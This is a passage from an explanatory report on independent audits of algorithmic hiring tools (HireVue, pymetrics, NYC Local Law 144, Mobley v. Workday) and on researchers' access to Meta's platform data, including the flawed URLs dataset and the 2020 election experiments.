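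The auditors' best defence is that cooperation let them read pymetrics' release checklist and try to corrupt its training data, which nobody outside the company could have done without its help. Wilson and colleagues argue that a cooperative audit lets independent experts see such things without the company fearing for its trade secrets or its users' privacy. They also think a narrow scope is necessary, because an audit can't clearly succeed or fail without criteria agreed in advance.

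ORCAA gave HireVue credit for commissioning an audit that no law required. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue released the results reflected a lack of legal standards. A tougher auditor might not be given access at all. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared she would find a problem they could not fix, and the companies would then lose "plausible deniability."

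Both teams stated their limits plainly, which helps people who read the reports much more than an employer who hears only that the software passed. The Northeastern contract gave some protection, since pymetrics could share the final report only whole and unedited. But the auditors' own summary went rather far. They wrote that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule," although they had the full data for only one model and had not examined results for real applicants. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* later cited pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, and described the audit as a check that the tests had no disparate impact on race or gender, without the auditors' qualifications.

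### The data that employers hold

Neither audit could show whether any employer hired fairly. A vendor holds the games, the videos and the scores, but the employer usually knows who got an interview, who got the job and how well they did it. Suppose a model recommends 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.9. The employer then interviews 40% of the recommended men and 30% of the recommended women. Overall, 20% of men and 13.5% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.675, but the vendor's records would still show 0.9.

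The vendor may lack data about earlier stages too. HireVue could see who abandoned an assessment halfway, but not who gave up before starting. It could check for bias by religion or disability only where clients had collected that information. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about race and gender.

ORCAA could describe HireVue's procedure for finding gaps between groups, mostly from what the company told it. The Northeastern team could show that the procedure at pymetrics worked on test data. Either team would also have needed a particular employer's cooperation to find out what happened to that employer's applicants.

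Vendors can follow the same person from one employer to the next, which gives them evidence that a single employer lacks. Researchers later used this kind of evidence at pymetrics.

### The companies and their audits since then

HireVue had begun to phase out facial analysis before ORCAA started its audit, and it removed the feature from older models as they came up for annual review. It also commissioned an audit by a specialist in workplace psychology, which came with a warning that the conclusions were "only as accurate as the information" the auditor had received (HireVue (2020)). HireVue says outside auditors began testing its algorithms in January 2023 under New York City's new hiring law. The company now also sells an AI Interviewer, which ORCAA did not examine.

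Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics in 2022. The auditing firm BABL AI then examined the pymetrics models for the New York law (*Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144*, 2023).

The best evidence on how the models treated real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026), which analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company shared the data voluntarily, on publication terms much like those in the Northeastern contract.

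Across all positions, the models recommended Black applicants at 84% of the rate of the most-recommended group, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The company's own researchers had also found no problem in pooled figures. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues applied it that way, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%, fell below the four-fifths threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions fell below the threshold.

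The 2020 audit could still be correct because, as the auditors had warned, a model can pass with a balanced group of earlier players and still fail with the applicants for a particular job. But the 2026 results show that a correct test before release was not enough, and that the yearly check should have been audited too. Pymetrics may have later withdrawn some of the failing models.

The researchers could also see how often people who applied to several positions were recommended for none. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. To find out whether applying more widely would have helped, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant in the results got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

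Even this study had no recorded race for about 60% of applicants, and the researchers did not know whom the employers finally hired. Harver did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). HR Dive quoted Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, as saying the results surprised her because she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data, and suggest that legislators consider making researcher access compulsory.

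## New York City's hiring audit law

HireVue and pymetrics paid for their audits voluntarily, but in July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Under Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, an employer may not use an automated tool to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law gives auditors no right to data and places no duties on the vendors that hold much of it.

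### Which employers need an audit

The law covers jobs based in the city, including remote jobs attached to an office there. Employers and employment agencies must comply, but the vendors that build the software do not have to. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to be based in New York.

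The statute, as quoted by Inside Privacy, applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and serves to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. The law does not cover software that only transcribes an interview or translates a CV.

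Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One gives the tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and a work sample and an interview 30% each. That employer needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't need one. Applicants can't see the weights. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way for anyone else to challenge that decision.

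Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry commenters wanted.

### Who may audit, and with what data

An auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still choose the auditor and pay the fee, much as the vendors did in the earlier voluntary audits. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had their early audits done by another department of the same company, although the rules don't allow this.

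The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use. The rules call all other data "test data." The data an auditor may use depends on the employer's situation.

| The employer | Data the audit may use |
|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Other employers' historical data, or test data |
| Has used it, but has too little data for a "statistically significant" audit | Historical data from several employers, if this employer adds its own, or test data |
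| Has enough data of its own | Its own historical data, alone or combined with other employers' data, but not test data |

The rules do not define how much data makes an audit statistically significant. If the auditor uses test data, the published summary must explain why and give the data's source. Cen and Alur note that an audit may also leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses this. The rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm.

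Pooling data makes it possible to audit a tool for a small employer, but the results may reveal very little about that employer. If it contributes 200 applicants to a pool of 20,000, its own record could be terrible without visibly changing the total. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting each tool used for one type of position as one audit. The researchers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it posted. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue tools that probably included results from the same underlying analyses.

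About 16% of the reports used test data. In some, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in others, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Neither kind of data can show how a tool treats real applicants.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

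The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward, or whom the tool puts in a particular class. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit must report the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The pymetrics auditors had agreed not to test such combinations, so the law requires more in this respect.

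A ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule that pymetrics applied to its models, but this is only a rule of thumb. Failing it does not prove that an employer broke the law, and an employer that passes can still be sued. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.33, as in one example in the city's rules, and keep using the tool. In that example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women.

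Using the median can also hide a gap. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each scores above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 9% of applicants, it might interview 12% of one group and 6% of the other, a ratio of 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure gaps across the whole range of scores, because employers choose their own cut-offs.

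### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants do not give their race or sex. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the calculation and reports only how many there were. In the following example, 300 applicants have no recorded group, and the second row shows facts the auditor does not have.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a recorded group | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 0.83 |
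| Applicants with no recorded group | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | Not calculated |
| All applicants | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 110 of 500 (22%) | 0.73 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.83 and a note that 300 people were missing. The true ratio of 0.73 is below four-fifths, but nobody could tell that from the audit.

Counting the missing applicants might also make the tool look better. Suppose the same 300 people included 40 successful applicants from group A and 30 from group B. The total number selected would still be 70, but the true ratio would be 0.92. The rules don't even require the employer to publish that total, which would narrow the range of possible ratios but not show which one is right.

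To find out how much this might matter in real audits, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratio each group could have if all the missing applicants belonged to it. In the example, group B's ratio could be anywhere from 0.48 to 1.90, assuming group A's rate is 30%. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Of the ratios the researchers could test, 70% might have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the researchers also tried dividing them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. Even then, 28% of the ratios might have been below 0.8.

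Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish the group's size and selection rate. This avoids drawing conclusions from very few people. In the reports Wright and colleagues examined, this exception removed about 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### What employers must publish

Before using a tool, an employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, or a link to one. The summary must give:

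- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios
- the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown

The summary must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, though the employer does not have to offer one.

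The city has no central collection of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them, and sometimes found that an employer or auditor had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. They could not find the date of first use for 86% of the audits, although the rules require it.

### How many employers posted audits

Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered well-known internships, so the results may be less typical of shops, warehouses or restaurants.

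The students found audits from 18 employers and applicant notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants.

These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders find no audit but can't tell whether the employer needed one. An employer with no audit on its website may have no automated tool, may have one that it considers exempt, or may have done the audit and kept the result private.

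### What auditors said about getting data

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had worked on these audits or knew the law well. The calculations were simple, but getting the data was often difficult. The employer needed the audit, but the vendor held the data and did not have to hand it over. One auditor called the vendor the "only adversarial" party and described having to be aggressive to get what the audit required. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access. Auditors often got only limited data, through a database or software interface that someone else controlled.

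Auditors also said the results would be easy to manipulate. The city gave almost no guidance on which records to sample, and one auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." An employer or vendor that chooses the records could do the same before the auditor sees them.

Some clients were reluctant to provide data until the first results looked bad, and then gave full access. This is worrying because a client whose first results looked good would have had no reason to provide more. Other clients had never recorded race or sex. Some auditors guessed them from applicants' names, which Groves and colleagues say the rules forbid. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women.

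These interviews show problems that can occur, but not how common they are. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and not every firm that had published an audit agreed to take part.

### How the city enforced the law

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum of $547,500 a year, although it's unclear whether the city could count each tool, job posting or applicant as a separate violation. They also say that enforcement depends on complaints and that the law doesn't let the department start investigations on its own. Job seekers can't complain about a tool if they don't know an employer is using it.

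In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective," according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about automated hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

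DLA Piper reports that department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Since the review, the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write clearer procedures, and interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools "where appropriate." The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector can't tell from a website how much weight an employer gives to a score.

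It is less clear how much has changed in practice. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, but DCI sells these audits, so it would benefit if employers took the advice. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) picked out three developments in AI employment law that August, and its item on New York City was still the Comptroller's audit.

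### Why so many audits are missing

Critics usually blame the freedom that the law gives employers, who can decide that it does not cover them or do the audit and hide a bad result. The evidence for each of these practices is different.

Employers do decide that they are exempt. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that an employer can "unilaterally opt out" by doing so. Wright and colleagues emailed the employers in their sample, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. But some of the 23 may have had no automated tool, or no jobs in New York, so the survey can't show how many had a tool that they had decided was exempt. The 26 were also a small share of the employers contacted.

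The best evidence that employers hide bad results comes from the auditors. Several told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. The reports that remained online contained 386 ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, whereas auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test.

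However, in the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, so employers do publish some unfavourable figures. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each. If nine low ratios in 386 were typical and fell at random, about half of all reports of that size would contain at least one. An employer may not worry much about a single low figure for a small group, but might still hide a report in which a large group did badly. Neither study could count the reports that employers never posted.

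Fear of legal action gives employers a reason to hide results, since a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fine. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing civil rights laws on the basis of disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than another, even without intent. Private lawsuits remain a threat, but if employers feared federal enforcement most, more of them should have posted audits since the order. Both studies stopped collecting reports before then, so they can't show whether this happened.

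Other explanations probably account for some of the missing audits:

- **The students missed them.** Two of the 26 employers that completed the survey supplied audits that the students had not found. That is a fairly high share, but employers with an audit to show had more reason to reply. Even if the same share of all 391 employers had an audit that the students missed, that would add only about 30.
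- **Employers were still looking for an auditor.** This was plausible in 2023, when the industry was new. But Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from the second half of 2023 and at most 19 from the first ten months of 2024. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25. A shortage of auditors should have eased over time.
- **Employers stopped using the tools.** One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had given them up for jobs in New York. If many did the same, the law changed their behaviour without producing any audits.
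- **Employers ignored the law.** With so little enforcement, an employer that knew it needed an audit had little to fear from skipping it.

The law's narrow definition, which employers have the right to apply themselves, seems the most likely main reason so few of them posted audits even after the first year. It can explain the low number even if no employer was dishonest. Some employers almost certainly hide bad results too, but nobody knows how many. The department could find out by asking a random sample of employers which tools they use, how they weigh the scores and whether they have an unpublished audit.

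### What a lawsuit can compel: *Mobley v. Workday*

A court can order a vendor to disclose evidence that an auditor under Local Law 144 has no right to demand. In 2023 the job applicant Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells employers a platform for handling applications. He alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates, including against applicants aged 40 or over. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to measure age discrimination.

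In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, a group case that people must choose to join. Workday had argued that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to leave applicants uninformed, and ordered the two sides to exchange information on how to reach them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the standard at this first stage is lenient and that meeting it allows discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Workday can later ask the court to break up the group, and the judge will then examine the evidence more strictly.

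The case has moved slowly since then. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs (2026) announced that applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join. Heather Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that a March 6 order on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the complaint changed little. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in June the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

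Discovery can reach a vendor's internal documents and its data from many employers, and the vendor can't avoid it by deciding that the law does not apply. A party that withholds relevant evidence risks penalties from the judge. But discovery happens only if somebody suspects discrimination and has enough evidence to get past the first motions. The evidence then goes to the other side's lawyers, not to the public, and a judge can order them to keep trade secrets confidential. If the parties settle before trial, most of the evidence may never become public.

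## Meta's voluntary data sharing with researchers

For years, academics who studied Facebook and Instagram could do little more than ask Meta for data, whereas a plaintiff can ask a court to make a company hand over evidence. Meta, which owns both platforms and was called Facebook until October 2021, gave researchers a dataset of the links that people shared, let a group of academics run experiments during the 2020 US election, and offered a tool for searching public posts. In each case, Meta decided what to share and for how long.

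### A dataset of shared links

In April 2018 Facebook was under pressure over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data without their consent. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that the company would share data with researchers studying disinformation. He hoped to have the first results by the end of that year, according to The New York Times' *Ahead Of 2020, Facebook Falls Short On Plan To Share Data* (2019).

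Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to run the project, and charities funded the research with $11 million (Stanford Law School's *Researchers Finally Get Access To Data On Facebook's Role In Political Discourse*). Social Science One approved the researchers, and Facebook had no say over their findings. Facebook therefore largely lacked two of the four points of control: who does the work and who edits the results. But it still supplied the data, and nobody outside the company could check that the data was complete.

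King and Persily recalled in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the data to take two months, but it took twenty. In 2019, some of the charities threatened to pull out unless Facebook delivered the data by September 30 (Poynter, 2019). More than a year and a half into the project, academics had only a reduced version that was "extremely limited in scientific value," according to Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee*.

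The main obstacle was privacy law. Facebook sometimes argued that European data protection law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ruled out any analysis of individual users' data, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but they acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a five-billion-dollar fine after Cambridge Analytica. They wanted regulators to protect companies that shared data for research, and even to make sharing compulsory.

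The full dataset came out in early 2020. It covered 38 million links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, and gave the number of users of each age, gender and country who had viewed, clicked or shared them. To settle the privacy dispute, Facebook added random noise to the counts, a method called differential privacy, so that nobody could tell whether a particular person was in the data. If 1,000 people clicked on a link, the dataset might show 960 or 1,030.

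Noise of this kind mostly cancels out in a total over many links, but it distorts relationships. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly shares depend on views, and the noise in the view counts varies as much as the true counts do. A simple regression then gives

estimated effect = true effect × variance of true counts / (variance of true counts + variance of noise)

or half the true effect. In more complicated analyses, the noise can exaggerate an effect or even reverse its direction, as Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, explain. They also show how to correct for it, which is possible because researchers know how much noise Facebook added. The corrected results are less precise.

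The threshold of 100 shares also made fake news overrepresented in the dataset, because among links that people see, fake news stories are more likely than others to be shared publicly. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the dataset with a representative sample of web users from the research firm Nielsen. In December 2018 fake news received 2.5% of the Nielsen sample's clicks from Facebook, but 7% of clicks on the links that had passed the threshold. Trends were unreliable too. According to *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, changes to Facebook's feed affected how many links reached 100 shares, which made trends in 46 very different countries look nearly identical.

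### Half of American users were missing

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had given misinformation researchers left out every US user whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its US users. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that researchers had been publishing studies based on the data for two years.

The half that remained consisted of people who had engaged with political pages, so they were not typical. In the original data, 10% of clicks in December 2018 went to fake news. After the correction, the figure was 7%. If the missing half had clicked on as many links as the others, only about 4% of their clicks would have gone to fake news:

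(10% + 4%) / 2 = 7%

A researcher with only the flawed data could not have made this correction, because it requires knowing that people are missing from the data and how they behave. As with the logs from nine products out of ten, more data of the same kind would only have made the wrong figure more precise. The error affected some studies more than others. Allen and colleagues had set out to show that the threshold exaggerated fake news, and it still did, but by a factor of three instead of four.

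Researchers received noisy totals for each link, with no list of users and no independent count to check the totals against. One clue to the error appeared before it became public, when Allen and colleagues applied the threshold to the Nielsen sample and got 7% instead of 10%. But the two sources differed in other ways, such as how many people used phones, which could have explained the gap.

Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, eventually found the error when he noticed that the researchers' data did not match a report on Facebook's most widely viewed content, which the company had published in August 2021 (Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*). Checking data against a second source is also the proposed remedy for fairwashing, but here both sources came from Facebook, and they would have matched if the company had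 left the same people out of the public report.

Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Some researchers said they had lost months of work, and one apparently worried that the company was undermining the research on purpose (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). That seems unlikely, since the error made Facebook look worse than it was. But an error in Facebook's favour would have been at least as hard for researchers to detect.

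### Who controlled the 2020 election studies

For its next project, Facebook let outside academics design experiments on its platforms but kept the raw data to itself. King and Persily announced in *New Data, New Datasets, New Research Projects* that Social Science One had chosen Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University (NYU) to lead the academics. Facebook (2020) published its own account of the terms, and Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues described in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* how the work was divided in practice.

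| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Choice of academics | Stroud and Tucker picked 15 others, and Meta had no veto |
| Money | Meta paid for the research, but the academics took nothing from it |
| Research questions | The academics proposed them, and Meta could refuse only for legal, privacy or practical reasons |
| Raw data | Meta's staff alone |
| Analysis | Mostly Meta's staff, while the academics checked the code and results |
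| Wording and conclusions | For each paper, a few academics had the last word |
| Publication | Meta could not block a paper, but could have confidential or personal information removed |

The academics sometimes watched Meta's staff work on a shared screen. Where possible, the academics repeated the analysis themselves on Meta's servers, using data that did not identify anyone.

The team also pre-registered the studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had results. The plans became public when the papers came out, so readers can see whether the researchers dropped an inconvenient result or changed their method.

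Allcott and colleagues' paper shows how pre-registration helps. The team had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta treated those figures as sensitive business information, so the paper gives only each person's use relative to the average. Without the plan, readers would not have known that anything was missing. Pre-registration could not prevent mistakes in the data, though. The team had matched the Instagram participants to the wrong ad records, and by the time they noticed, they had cut the links to people's accounts to protect privacy. They could recover the right records for only 13% of the participants, but the main results did not depend on the ad records.

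### The chronological-feed experiment

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to decide which posts appear first. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without it. From late September to late December 2020, they showed a randomly chosen group the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual feed. About 23,000 consenting users took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

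People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they also saw 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Yet their political knowledge did not change significantly, and neither did their polarisation, measured either by their positions on issues or by their dislike of the other party.

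Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may already have had their effect over the years, or people may have formed their political views from many other sources. The experiment can't show what would have happened if everyone had switched, because the participants' friends still had the usual feed.

Meta drew a stronger conclusion from the results. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research showing little evidence that the platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarisation. This is easy to defend because hardly anyone had claimed that those features alone were the cause. *Science*, which published the paper, and several of the academics objected to Meta's interpretation.

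### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, followed the project as an unpaid independent observer. He sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it amounted to "independence by permission" and should not be a model for future work. He explained why to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

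The academics had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, the academics wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta's researchers told them no. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics mentioned how useful the data would have been. A Meta researcher replied that they could have provided network data, and that another team in the project was using a different kind of it. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding.

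Meta's staff also influenced which papers came out first. They recommended starting with the experiments, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects, and the press first reported that Facebook had not changed people's politics. But the experiments were the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner thought the evidence was consistent with either reason for the recommendation.

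The academics were free to interpret their findings, but Meta would not let them invent new versions of the feed, such as one designed to reduce polarisation. They could only remove things from the feed, reorder it or ask people to leave the platform. Wagner also doubted that refusing money, as the academics had, would work elsewhere, because researchers in many countries could not afford to do so. The Northeastern team had accepted payment from pymetrics for a similar reason.

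### Emergency changes during the experiment

Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 emergency changes, or "break-glass" measures, some of which reduced the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that these measures changed the control group's feed halfway through the experiment by Guess and colleagues, who had not reported the change.

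Bagchi and colleagues used a later version of the shared-links dataset to estimate the effect of the emergency changes. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than usual. In the experiment, the usual feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, so the emergency changes might explain a good part of the difference.

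A rough calculation suggests how much. If the emergency changes had lowered the control group's exposure by 24% throughout the experiment, the difference without them would have been

1 − (1 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.22

or 22% instead of 40.9%. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after election day, which brings the figure back up to about 32%. Both figures assume that the changes caused the whole drop and did not affect the chronological feed. They also combine a measure of news links with a measure of all posts. The usual feed probably did filter out some untrustworthy content in ordinary times, but less than the paper implied.

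The finding on polarisation is harder to assess. The emergency changes widened the difference in how much untrustworthy content the two feeds showed, yet people's attitudes still did not diverge. However, the changes may have calmed the usual feed in other ways, so an ordinary feed might be more polarising than the one the control group saw.

*Science* published a letter from the critics with an editorial warning readers about the problem. Its editor, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. The paper had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different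 results. These are fair answers to a charge of interference, but they don't describe the control group's feed. A congressional committee received the full list of 63 measures, but the public has descriptions of only 12, from a leaked memo (Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*).

The academics had pre-registered their plans, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could improve its feed only while the study lasts. They do not accuse Meta of doing this, and the election alone could explain the changes.

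The same emergency measures overlapped with the project's latest experiment. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, removed posts by repeat offenders from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers and found no effect on attitudes. The measures weakened the test because they had already removed some of the same material from everyone's feed. On Facebook, the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

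But the paper's other main result comes from the records of 231 million Facebook accounts, which only Meta could have supplied. Untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of what the median user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all such content. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice, so the true figures are probably higher.

### Access that Meta took away

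Meta did not repeat the project for the 2024 election. A week before the vote, US Senator Markey (2024) wrote to the company to ask why. Bagchi and colleagues noted that the shared-links dataset had not been updated since 2022 either.

Researchers who did not rely on Meta's cooperation could also lose access. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy at NYU ran the Ad Observatory, which tracked political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. The researchers could use these copies to look for political ads missing from Facebook's public archive and to study how advertisers chose their audiences.

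In August 2021 Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts, apps and pages. It said the extension collected data without authorisation, including data about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the FTC. The researchers denied collecting private information about users, and an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for public-interest research. The journalist Mathew Ingram noted that Facebook also pointed to the data it did share, including the ad archive. But the project existed partly to check that archive, so the archive could not replace it.

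CrowdTangle's closure affected far more people. Facebook had bought the tool in 2016, and journalists and researchers used it to search public posts and see which were spreading fastest. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US election.

Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, opened in 2023 and covers public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its main advantage over CrowdTangle is that it shows how many times people viewed a post. CrowdTangle mostly showed reactions, comments and shares, which reveal little about people who read a post without responding. But researchers have to apply for access through an archive at the University of Michigan and do much of their analysis in a secure environment. Applicants must work for a university or another non-profit, which excludes most newsrooms. Researchers in the EU can also invoke a legal right to platform data, and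 the European Commission has brought a case against Meta over how it handles their requests.

### Collecting data without permission

The Ad Observatory relied on data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of what a platform shows them or records about them. Users can install an extension, or they can download their own data and pass it on, as European data protection law entitles them to. The company does not pick the participants or prepare the data, so it has much less chance to select what researchers see.

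Donated data has other limitations. Volunteers may be more educated or more suspicious of the platform than most users. Browser extensions generally miss what people see in phone apps, where much social media use takes place. A donated feed can also include posts by friends who never agreed to take part, so Facebook's privacy objection had some basis. And a platform can break an extension by redesigning its pages.

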